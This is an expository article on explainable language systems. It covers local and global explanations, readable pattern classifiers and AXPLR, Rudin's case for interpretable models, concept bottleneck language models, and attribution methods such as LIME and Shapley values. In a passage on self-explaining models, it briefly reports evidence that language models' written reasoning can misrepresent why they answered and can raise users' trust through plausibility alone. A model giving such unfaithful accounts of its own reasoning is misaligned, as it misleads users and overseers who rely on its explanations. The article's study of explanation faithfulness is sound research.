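# Explainable language systems: trade-offs among explanation scope, model depth and the human role

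## Scope, model and human role: the three choices

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of computer science that explains why an AI model gave a particular output or how the model works in general. As Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues noted in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020), language systems traditionally used mostly rules, decision trees and similar techniques that a person could follow from input to result. Deep neural networks then gave better results but were much harder to follow, and a research field developed in response.

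In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) define explainability as the extent to which one can present a model's internal mechanics to a human in understandable terms. They trace most of the confusion about the term to the questions of which mechanics and which human are meant. Someone who builds an explainable language system has to settle both questions and also decide what kind of model to build. The three choices are scope, which is whether to explain one output or the whole model; depth, which is how simple or layered the model is; and the human role, which is what the reader will do with the explanation.

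### A classifier of restaurant reviews

Take a program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022), in *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers*, follow one such classifier through the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant." The classifier looks for patterns that a person can read. Four of them match, and each adds a weight that training has fixed:

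| Pattern | Words it matches | Contribution to "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| "nothing", then a positive word, with at most two other words in between | nothing better | −0.9 |
| the word "nothing" | nothing | −0.4 |
| any positive word | better | +1.2 |
| "hot", then "sausages" | hot sausages | +0.5 |

The program adds these numbers to a constant of −0.1 and gets 0.3. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns 0.3 into a probability of 0.57, which is above one half, so the label is positive. This model is shallow because it combines human-readable features in one simple step.

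A deep model computes its own features through many layers. A convolutional neural network, a common deep classifier before today's language models, turns each word into a list of numbers and slides filters learned in training over runs of two, three or four words. It keeps the highest value each filter finds and passes those values through further layers to reach a probability for each label. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) argue in *FIND* that people cannot interpret the intermediate numbers or the parameters that produce them, so they cannot use what they know about reviews to correct the model.

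A large language model is also a deep model, but it has billions of parameters and writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, so "positive" is just one of the things it might write about the sausages. It can also draft the restaurant's reply to the diner, or write a paragraph on why it chose the label. The two classifiers above can't produce this kind of self-explanation, which is a model's account of its own output in ordinary language. Some explanation methods that worked on classifiers become computationally impractical at billions of parameters, according to Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*.

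### Local and global scope

A local explanation accounts for one output on one input, while a global explanation accounts for the model's general behavior. Lertvittayakumjorn (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a talk at Imperial College London, expresses the difference as two questions about a model f: why does f(x) equal a, and how does f work? For the restaurant classifier, "it found *hot sausages*" is a local explanation, and the full list of patterns and weights is a global one.

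The talk shows six forms of local explanation for one negative review of a boring book. The shortest is the single word "boring". A feature attribution scores each part of the input by how much it pushed the output up or down, and a display can show these scores as shading over the text. A counterfactual swaps "boring" for "awesome" to show a change that would have led to a different prediction. The other three are a similar review from the training data, a rule (if "very" and "boring" both occur, predict negative, with a precision of 94.7%), and a written sentence giving the reason.

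In the shallow classifier, local and global explanations overlap because "any positive word" adds 1.2 to the score of every review in which it matches. Someone who has read a few local explanations therefore already knows part of the global one. This may not hold for a deep network, where the effect of a word can depend on everything around it. An explanation can also cover a group of outputs, such as all the negative reviews that a classifier wrongly labels positive, but few have explored this intermediate scope.

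### Where an explanation comes from, and whether to believe it

A model-inherent explanation, such as the table of four weights, is read directly from an interpretable model. A post-hoc explanation needs an extra procedure after training. LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, makes many altered copies of a review, records how the classifier labels each, and fits a small weighted sum of words to the results. That sum is a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate another so that people can read it instead. Most explanation techniques for large language models are post-hoc, according to *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026).

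Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the output. Plausibility is how well it agrees with human judgement, whether or not it is faithful. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two extreme cases. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but nobody would find it convincing. An explanation compiled by asking readers which words would have decided the matter for them would be perfectly plausible but have nothing to do with the model.

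The sausage review shows a milder version of the same gap. Ranked by weight, the main reason for the positive label is "better", at 1.2, which is faithful to the arithmetic. But the two patterns containing "nothing" subtract 1.3, more than "better" adds. Without "hot sausages", the total would be −0.2 and the label would be negative. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni therefore regard "hot sausages" as the real reason. They think people will not find the ranked list plausible, because it treats patterns that offset each other as if they were independent.

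When an explanation looks wrong, a reader cannot tell from that alone whether the fault is in the model or the explanation. If the highlighted words in a restaurant review are "the" and "a", the model may really be relying on them, or the explanation may be unfaithful. Plausibility also depends on the reader, since a diagram of relevance scores flowing through network layers may suit a developer but mean nothing to a diner.

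Fidelity and utility are easily confused with faithfulness and plausibility. Some authors use fidelity to mean faithfulness, but the term is more useful in a narrower sense, for how often or how closely a surrogate reproduces the outputs of the model it imitates. A surrogate could match every label through a different process. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, treats utility, or whether an explanation helps people do what they set out to do, as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility.

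### The four-cell grid, and who is missing from it

Danilevsky and colleagues sorted 50 papers from the main language-processing conferences of the previous seven years by the scope of the explanation and by whether it arises as part of making the prediction ("self-explaining") or takes additional work afterwards.

| | Self-explaining | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | 35 papers. Example: attention weights, which a network computes while labelling a review | 11 papers. Example: LIME applied to one label |
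| **Global** | 1 paper. Example: a set of rules that is itself the classifier | 3 papers. Example: a readable surrogate for the whole classifier |

Only four of the 50 surveyed papers gave global explanations, partly because the survey focused on explanations that justify predictions. Danilevsky and colleagues also note that researchers seldom describe rule sets and decision trees as "explainable AI" because everyone can already see how they work. The papers that carry the label are therefore about opaque models and mostly explain single outputs. They suspect this is an oversight, since transparent models would be good for testing explanation methods. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* says local explanations are still the more common emphasis because individual predictions are easier to inspect and check.

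The columns don't measure model depth or show which explanations are trustworthy. Most of the 35 local self-explaining papers concern neural networks, whose attention weights count as self-explaining because the network produces them on the way to its answer. A language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers would also count as self-explaining, but Ziems and colleagues report evidence that such reasoning can systematically misrepresent why the model answered as it did. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes reasons given alongside or after the answer as generally a separate narrative, not a verifiable log of the computation.

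The grid leaves out the reader. Danilevsky and colleagues assumed a single kind of reader, an end user who wants to know how the model arrived at its result, so they had no reason to sort explanations by audience. They saw the difficulty and closed with a call to connect explainability to its audience. They asked whether a system is explainable if it shows a program that yields the answer but hides how it came up with the program. It may be for some readers. Lyu and colleagues list the target audience among the properties of an explanation but leave it out of their table comparing methods, because it depends on the task and the particular use. That is a fair reason to omit it from such a table, but the omission doesn't help someone designing a system for a particular use.

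The proportions seem to change with the reader. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021), a survey with the same title as the talk, covers 15 studies in which people, or simulated people, used explanations to repair a model. Five used global explanations, compared with four of the 50 papers in the other survey. The comparison is rough because the two surveys selected papers by different rules, but the difference is what one would expect if scope depends partly on the reader's task. Explanations that do not fit the reader can also do harm. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites studies in which such explanations led to inappropriate reliance even when the evidence in them was technically correct.

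### Four human roles

An evaluator judges whether an explanation describes the model well and whether the model looks sound. One way to do this is to measure simulatability, which is how well a person can predict the model's outputs after seeing its explanations.

A debugger wants to find and remove anything the model has learned that it should not be using. For example, the review classifier might have learned to treat the name of one restaurant chain as a sign of a negative review.

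An end user has to decide whether to accept a particular output. The explanation should support appropriate reliance, which means accepting the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation that makes people accept more outputs, whether right or wrong, does not achieve this.

A learner wants to know what the model has found that people could use on their own. Detecting deceptive reviews is a good example, because most people are bad at it. For the same reason, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider the task unsuitable for debugging by lay people, who have no reliable knowledge to offer the model.

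The appropriate human role depends partly on how good the model is. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) uses a three-way division from earlier work, in which people can learn from a system that outperforms them, gain confidence in one that performs about as well as they do, and check and improve one that performs worse.

These are roles, not job titles. A developer may both train and debug a model, or may bring in doctors to inspect a classifier of medical records. An office worker who corrects the categories that an email program suggests is both an end user and a debugger. Some people affected by a system hold none of the four roles. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a patient whose physician takes notes with a language model, and who may never see the model's output or an explanation of it.

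### The three choices in one thesis

*Explainable NLP for Human-AI Collaboration*, Lertvittayakumjorn's 2022 doctoral thesis at Imperial College London, illustrates all three choices in text classification. In the first part, evaluators judged local explanations of a convolutional network. In the second, debuggers used a global explanation of a similar network to find and switch off features that looked irrelevant. The third part used a shallow model, the kind that labelled the sausage review, and gave its local explanations to people learning an unfamiliar task.

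Each combination of choices is reasonable. Debuggers got a global view because repairs made one prediction at a time can add up to a worse model overall, as Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues argue in *FIND*. Learners got patterns because people can read and remember them. But no two parts of the thesis differ in just one choice. The first and second parts differ in both scope and role, and the first and third differ in both model and role. The thesis is useful for identifying the three choices, but if explanations helped in one part and not in another, readers could not tell from the thesis alone which choice was responsible.

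### What one choice costs another

A choice that helps on one axis often costs something on another. In one case there is a proof. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that four things cannot all hold together: a complex environment, good performance, an interpretable explanation and complete faithfulness. Interpretability is hard to define mathematically, so they replaced it with something it requires, namely that the explanation be short. They measured performance by perplexity, a standard score of how badly a model predicts text, and complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the right output from the input. Up to small terms, the result is:

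expected log-perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ expected complexity of the output given the input

If the right-hand side is large, something on the left must be large too, so the model predicts badly or the explanation is too long to read. A shallow classifier with four weights is its own short and complete explanation, so it must predict badly on a complicated task.

The theorem covers less than its title suggests. "Completely faithful" here means that a program could use the explanation to compute the probability of every output for every input, to any desired precision. This requirement applies to global explanations, and it concerns the model's behaviour more than its inner workings. The theorem does not cover a faithful explanation of a single label on a single review, and Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application.

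Researchers disagree about whether a readable model must be less accurate. Danilevsky et al. and Lyu et al. both cite studies on each side. The trade-off in scope is clearer. Global explanations of a complex model tend to lose the detail needed to find smaller faults, while local explanations keep that detail but have to be read one example at a time.

Faithfulness and plausibility can conflict, depending on the reader's role. Someone checking whether a model is correct needs a faithful explanation, even if it is ugly. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2022) describe a decision tree that takes fifteen steps to reach its answer. The path is a faithful explanation, but hardly anyone could follow it. A simpler post-hoc account might satisfy an end user better but be less true to the tree. The conflict is sharper with language models because they easily produce fluent reasoning, and Ziems and colleagues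 warn that such reasoning may raise users' trust because it sounds plausible.

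## Simple models whose weights can be read

The program that labelled the sausage review is a pattern-based logistic regression. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni count a pattern as 1 if it matches the text and 0 if it doesn't, so only matching patterns add to the weighted sum. The full list of weights therefore explains the classifier as a whole, and the same list explains its label for a particular text when limited to the patterns that match.

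### Patterns as features

Simple text classifiers usually take single words or short runs of words as features. They cannot use words that never appeared in training, and thousands of weighted words give a reader little sense of what the model has learned. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni instead used GrASP, an algorithm that searches two sets of texts for patterns that distinguish them. A pattern can specify an exact word, a part of speech, a word from a list of positive words, or any member of a category. For example, "my" followed by a kind of relative matches "my husband".

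They trained classifiers on three sets of English texts: clothing reviews from Amazon (positive or negative), text messages (spam or not) and hotel reviews (genuine or fake). Each classifier had 100 or 200 patterns and a constant, which determines the probability for a text that matches no pattern. In the spam classifier the constant is −5.8, so such a message has a 0.3% probability of being spam, and it takes a lot of evidence to change that label. In the clothing classifier it is −0.26, which gives a 44% probability of "positive", so a little evidence either way can decide the label.

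A readable model can still have long explanations. Messages that the classifier labelled as spam matched about 35 patterns on average. The patterns also seem to have reduced accuracy on the hotel reviews, where the classifier scored 85.3% and a linear classifier using single words scored 89.1%, a difference of 12 reviews out of 320. Both models are shallow, so depth does not explain the gap.

### How a correct list of weights can mislead

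In a flat list of the sausage review's four patterns ranked by contribution, "better" comes first, although Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni see "hot sausages" as the real reason for the label. Every number in the list is correct, and the problem comes from how the patterns overlap.

The pattern "nothing" followed by a positive word can match only if the patterns "nothing" and "any positive word" also match, so its weight of −0.9 is always added to theirs. For "nothing better", the three weights sum to −0.9 − 0.4 + 1.2 = −0.1. The phrase therefore has almost no effect on the result, but the flat list shows one strong reason for the label and two against it.

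The global list has the same problem. Phrases that match "nothing, then a positive word" move the score by only a tenth of a point, but the list shows −0.9 next to that pattern, so a reader could reasonably conclude that such phrases make a review strongly negative.

### Recomputing the reasons without changing the answer

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's remedy, AXPLR, draws on computational argumentation, a branch of AI that represents a debate as a graph of arguments that support or attack one another. Each matching pattern becomes an argument. The sign of the pattern's weight determines which label the argument is for, and the size of the weight is the argument's starting strength. The constant becomes a default argument, which in this example is for "negative" and has a strength of 0.1.

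The next step links patterns that overlap. One pattern is more specific than another if every text that matches the first also matches the second, but not the other way round. A pattern supports another it is linked to if both indicate the same label, and attacks it if they indicate different labels. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni were unsure which way the links should run, so they built two variants. In the top-down variant, specific patterns act on general ones, and the most general patterns act on the default argument. In the bottom-up variant, general patterns act on specific ones, and the most specific patterns act on the default argument.

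AXPLR then recomputes each strength:

strength = starting strength + shares from supporters − shares from attackers

An argument's share is its strength divided by the number of arguments it acts on. In the top-down variant, "nothing better" has a strength of 0.9 and acts on two patterns, so its share for each is 0.45. "Nothing" rises to 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85, and "better" falls to 1.2 − 0.45 = 0.75. The default argument ends at 0.1 + 0.85 − 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.3.

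In the bottom-up variant, "nothing" supports "nothing better" and "better" attacks it, so its strength is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.1. The default argument again has a strength of 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3. A strength of −0.3 for "negative" is the same as 0.3 for "positive", so both variants reproduce the classifier's score. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prove that they always do. Each argument passes on its whole strength, split among its links, so every weight reaches the default argument exactly once.

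With plus signs for "positive" and minus signs for "negative", the three accounts of the same prediction look like this:

| Reason | Flat list | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nothing better" | −0.9 | included in the next two rows | −0.1 |
| "nothing" | −0.4 | −0.85 | included above |
| "better" | +1.2 | +0.75 | included above |
| "hot sausages" | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| constant | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
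| **Total** | **+0.3** | **+0.3** | **+0.3** |

The default argument began on the negative side and ended on the positive side, so "nothing", a reason for "negative", appears to support a positive prediction. To make the graph easier to read, AXPLR moves any argument whose strength has fallen below zero to the other label and renames its links as support or attack to match. The graph then behaves more like an ordinary debate. For instance, an argument with attackers and no supporters always ends up weaker than it started. The graphs satisfied three of eleven such formal properties before the change and nine after it.

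Only the bottom-up variant ranks "hot sausages" first. The top-down variant still ranks "better" above it, by 0.75 to 0.5. The regression cannot be used to determine which ranking is right, because it does not contain the recomputed strengths. AXPLR matches the classifier's output exactly, but how it divides credit among overlapping patterns is a design decision. The bottom-up ranking also does not quite match the explanation most people would give, which is that the sentence is positive because "nothing better than" is high praise. The classifier does not capture the meaning of that phrase.

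A user sees a short list taken from the graph and can unfold each entry to see the patterns behind it. To find out how long the list should be, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni counted how many supporting reasons it took to outweigh all the opposing ones. One to three were enough for 80% of the clothing reviews, and three or four for 80% of the hotel reviews.

### Testing the new ranking on people

If AXPLR's strengths are more plausible than the flat weights, they should match people's judgement more closely. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 500 clothing reviews and 500 text messages to test this. They asked crowd workers to rate how strongly each pattern or matched phrase pointed to one label or the other, on a scale from −2 to 2. Five workers answered each question, and the researchers correlated the average ratings with the scores from each explanation method, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

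For phrases from the clothing reviews, the correlation rose from 0.529 with the flat list to 0.688 with top-down AXPLR and 0.634 with bottom-up AXPLR. The recomputed strengths account for the gain. When the researchers kept the patterns that top-down AXPLR selects but used their original weights, the correlation was only 0.487.

The top-down variant did best, which is a little surprising because it ranks "better" ahead of "hot sausages". The test's design may partly explain this. Workers rated each phrase without seeing the review, and someone who sees only "better" will probably call it positive. To avoid ambiguous cases, the researchers also used only texts for which the classifier gave its answer a probability above 0.9, which would have excluded the sausage review, at 0.574. So the test shows that AXPLR's scores agree better with people's view of isolated phrases from clear reviews, but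 not how well it handles ambiguous ones.

The spam results are much less reliable because the workers hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.001 for patterns and 0.118 for matched phrases, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.210 and 0.358 for the clothing reviews. Words like "win", "call" and "mobile" appear in both spam and ordinary messages, and the workers had no context to go by, whereas "worthless" is a bad sign in any clothing review. For matched phrases, the correlations ran from −0.047 to 0.125, but an average of such inconsistent ratings is a poor standard for judging any explanation.

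Although AXPLR's explanations were more plausible, people who used them to learn to spot fake hotel reviews did only about as well as people who used the flat list.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

AXPLR adds an explanation to a model that people could already read, whereas most explanation methods start from a model that nobody can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that starting from an unreadable model is a mistake when the stakes are high, and that courts, hospitals and banks should use models that are interpretable from the start.

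Her main argument is that a separate explanation of a black box has to be wrong somewhere. If it were right everywhere it would be equivalent to the model, and one could throw the model away and keep the explanation. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. (AXPLR escapes this objection only because it rearranges the weights of a readable model.)

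Rudin argues that a surrogate can match a model's outputs closely without using the same features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that race mattered in it, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could imitate a program that doesn't. Rudin doesn't claim to know how COMPAS works, but she argues that the linear model could not show it.

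She also calls it a myth that a model must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. She reports that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on tabular data with meaningful columns. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading the models to find faults in the data and then correcting them. Similarly, COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, but a machine-learned list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida.

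This is good evidence against needless complexity, but weaker evidence about deep networks. Rudin notes that COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and that its documentation suggests people could interpret it if they could see it. Her claim about equal accuracy is also strongest for structured data, which does not include text such as a restaurant review. She argues that some kinds of interpretability are possible in computer vision without losing accuracy, but her detailed examples are mostly risk scores and rule lists.

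According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later restatement by Rudin and colleagues, a dataset often allows a great many models of roughly equal accuracy, known as the Rashomon set, and a developer can look for a readable one among them. Finding one is a reasonable hope for a task with two labels. Suzuki and Wang's proof that no short explanation can completely describe a model that performs well on a sufficiently complex task limits that hope for open-ended text.

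Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more work. Finding the best short rule list is computationally hard, an expert has to decide what counts as readable, and many organisations have no one trained to build such models. Companies can also earn more from a secret model than from a three-rule model that anyone can copy. She therefore suggests a requirement that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require developers to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

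### Replies to Rudin

In science, an imperfect explanation of a model may still be useful. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, separates understanding a model from understanding the part of nature it was trained on, which may be what a biologist mainly cares about. If an approximate explanation suggests a hypothesis that an experiment then confirms, the explanation was useful whether or not it matched the model's arithmetic. Oh accepts much of the evidence against post-hoc explanations, including a proof that popular feature-attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves, and asks for careful validation.

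The defence covers predictive models in scientific research and excludes proprietary systems and models that generate text. Rudin is concerned with finding faults in models and with high-stakes decisions. A judge setting bail, for example, cannot test an explanation by experiment before deciding whether to believe it. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest.

Another reply is that interpretable models may not be easier for people to understand. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes an experiment, covering two areas of public policy, in which people did not necessarily find interpretable models more explainable than black boxes. It also warns that people can find an explanation convincing simply because someone gave them one, so their approval doesn't show that the explanation of the black box was correct. Still, the result is evidence against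 assuming that visible weights make a model understandable, as is the flat list for the sausage review. A practical objection is that an organisation that cannot rebuild an old system may have to add explanations afterwards.

### A readable last layer on a language model

A concept bottleneck model combines a deep network with a last step that people can read. The network scores a text on named concepts, such as "overpriced" or "generous portion sizes", and a weighted sum of those scores gives the label. This sum has the same form as the sausage calculation, with concepts in place of patterns.

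In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built such classifiers on RoBERTa, a pretrained language model. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each label, which gave 248 concepts for Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. A second model scored each review on each concept by how similar the two were in meaning. The researchers corrected these scores, trained the network to reproduce them, and then fitted a linear layer with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

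The resulting classifier labelled 98.1% of the Yelp test reviews correctly, compared with 97.8% for ordinary RoBERTa. On three other datasets, its accuracy ranged from 0.6 points lower than RoBERTa's to 0.1 points higher. Taken at face value, these results show that the model can be made interpretable with almost no loss of accuracy.

The correction step makes the result harder to interpret. For each training review, it zeroes the score of every concept that belongs to the wrong label. In a positive review where the customer loves the food but complains about the bill, the score for "overpriced" becomes zero. The concept scores therefore give the network information about the correct label as well as about the concepts. Without the correction, accuracy on Yelp was 93.1%.

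Researchers call this kind of problem leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes concept scores that carry extra information about the label or about other concepts, which raises accuracy but makes the concepts less meaningful. One of Sun and colleagues' tests is consistent with leakage. When they deleted the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier, 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. Another language model classified 79% of those reviews as complaining about the price. It may have misclassified the other 564, or the "overpriced" score may have reflected general dissatisfaction.

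Strict yes-or-no concepts leak less because they carry less information, but they also lower accuracy, as *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) explains for image classifiers. Poorly chosen concepts can also lower accuracy, since a bottleneck may throw away whatever they fail to cover (*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, 2026). To address this, *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) has a language model propose new concepts and uses a statistical test to keep or reject them. It reports that the resulting model often beats black-box models, so at least some of the usual loss in accuracy comes from using the wrong concepts.

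*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) does not use a prepared list of concepts. It attaches small modules to several layers of a language model, trains them to produce a limited set of scores, and bases the final prediction on those scores. Another language model proposes names for the scores only after training, using the phrases that trigger them. This avoids teaching the network false concept labels, but some scores may have no clear name.

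| Study and task | Measure | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, Yelp reviews | Accuracy | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| Sun and colleagues, news topics | Accuracy | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Ranjbar and colleagues, news topics | Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Ranjbar and colleagues, toxic comments | F1 (balances misses and false alarms) | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| Ranjbar and colleagues, missing verb | Right word ranked first | 52.7% | 50.8% |
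| Ranjbar and colleagues, missing verb | Right word in top ten | 86.8% | 80.9% |

Performance drops only a little when there are few labels, and more when the model has to pick a word from its whole vocabulary. On the missing-verb task, the concept model was slightly better at auxiliaries such as "is" but clearly worse at other verbs, which have many more candidates.

Ranjbar and colleagues also tested whether the model uses its concepts. For comments it had correctly identified as toxic, removing the ten scores that most supported the prediction lowered the probability by 0.35 on average, while removing ten at random lowered it by 0.003. The test shows that the model relies on the scores, but it can't show that they are named correctly. In a similar test on emotion labels, the largest effect came from a comparison model that had not been trained to make its scores resemble concepts.

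Models that write text need far more concepts than anyone is likely to name, so designers usually add a side channel of unnamed features. The model may then rely mostly on that channel instead of the named concepts. Sun and colleagues trained the side channel to contain as little information about the named concepts as possible, which made it easier to steer the output by turning a concept up or down. But the only concepts were the dataset's labels, such as "sport" or "business", and the text became less fluent on three of the four datasets. On Yelp, its perplexity was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model (lower is better).

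A much larger attempt is Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts and built a concept layer into the model just before its output. The layer adds up the contributions of the concepts and an unnamed remainder, so the score of every possible next word splits exactly into those parts.

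The researchers trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer reduced performance slightly, and the loss did not grow with scale. Larger models also relied more on the concepts and less on the remainder for their predictions. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That gap reflects both the concept layer and the other models' extra training, so the comparison with and without the layer is better evidence on the trade-off.

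None of these systems is fully readable. Anyone can check whether the words "hot sausages" occur in a review, but a deep network determines whether the review counts as "overpriced", and the weights of the last layer don't show how.

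## Explaining a single output of an opaque model

To find out why a deep network scored a review as "overpriced", a developer can run the network on altered copies of the review and see how the score changes, or trace the score back through the layers. Both are local post-hoc methods, most of which produce feature attributions. *Explainability of Large Language Models* groups attribution methods by whether they alter the input, use gradients, fit a surrogate model or break the output down into contributions. Other local methods return an edited text or a set of training examples instead of attributions.

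### Deleting words

The simplest method removes one word, runs the model again and compares the two scores:

importance of a word = score of the full text − score of the text without the word

The developer needs only a numerical score for the output, not access to the inside of the model. With more access, the same procedure can be applied to other things, as *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) does with phrases, hidden units and single numbers in a word's vector (the list of numbers that represents the word inside a network). The paper also looks for deletions that improve the model's decision, since these can expose words the model should not be relying on.

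Deleting one word at a time works fairly well on the sausage review, which has a score of 0.3. Removing either "hot" or "sausages" lowers the score to −0.2, so each word gets 0.5. Removing "better" stops two patterns from matching, one worth 1.2 and the other −0.9, so "better" gets only 0.3. "Nothing" gets −1.3. The method gives the highest values to the two words that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni regard as the real reason, without anyone having to look at the weights.

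Deleting a word and measuring the change in the model's score can give that word too much or too little credit. If a classifier adds 0.5 for the phrase "hot sausages", deleting either word removes the full 0.5, so each word is credited with 0.5 even though the phrase added it only once. Synonyms cause the opposite error. If the classifier counts "any positive word" only once, deleting either "delicious" or "wonderful" from "delicious and wonderful" changes nothing, so both words get zero credit. A text with a word missing may also be unlike anything in the training data, in which case some of the change in score comes from the oddness of the text.

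### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which removes several words at a time and uses a regression to separate their effects:

1. Write the text as a row of ones, one for each word it contains.
2. Make copies in which a random selection of the ones become zeros, and run the classifier on the text that each copy represents.
3. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
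4. Pick K words with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.

The last step minimises the sum of weight × (classifier's output − surrogate's output)² over all the copies. The reader gets K words with a coefficient for each. Like deletion, LIME needs only the model's outputs, but many more of them. With 5,000 copies, explaining a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining an image network took about ten minutes.

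One of the original examples of LIME explains a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re" among the main reasons for the prediction. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned from the posts' headers, which would be of little use for classifying other text.

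LIME represents a text as a list of words that are present or absent, so it cannot show that a model depends on word order. If the model is very non-linear even near the original text, no weighted sum of words will be faithful. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the sum fits the model's outputs on the altered copies of the text and showing the reader that figure alongside the explanation.

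### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to text, the procedure starts with no words, adds them one at a time and records how much each word changes the score when it arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. For a text of M words, this is the same as:

value of word i = sum over every set S of other words of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ score(S with i) − score(S) ]

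Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores and a baseline must add up to the model's output (local accuracy). An absent feature must score zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall (consistency). LIME's usual weights for the altered copies of the input violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

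Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values, and they named the resulting method Kernel SHAP. It gives the most weight to copies of the text that keep nearly all of the words or hardly any, and the least to copies that keep about half. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty text, so the fit has to match the model's output on both exactly.

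Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a score for every subset of the words, and a 20-word review has just over a million subsets. In practice, developers estimate the values from a sample of subsets. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several ways to do this, including shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model but require access to the model's internals.

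The result also depends on what "absent" means. Lundberg and Lee average over the values a missing feature could have taken, usually assuming that features are independent, although words in a sentence are not. Under this assumption, each feature in a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of its features, gets its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If half of all reviews contained a positive word, "better" in the sausage review would get 0.6 instead of 1.2.

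### Gradients and relevance propagation

Someone who can see inside the network can use gradients to score all the words at once, with one pass forward through the network and one pass back. A word's gradient measures how fast the output would change if the numbers in the word's vector changed slightly, so its size shows how sensitive the output is to that word. Multiplying the gradient by the vector ("gradient × input") gives a signed score that roughly estimates the word's contribution.

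A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, but removing a word is a large change. Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), therefore averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline, which for text can be a vector of zeros, to the real input. Most points on this line don't correspond to any actual word. The method then multiplies the average by the distance covered. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real text and the baseline, a property called completeness.

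Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the units in the layer below in proportion to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input words, keeping the total constant. This is straightforward when a layer computes a weighted sum. But language models also multiply computed quantities together, especially in attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others. There is no obvious way to divide the score for a product among the quantities multiplied.

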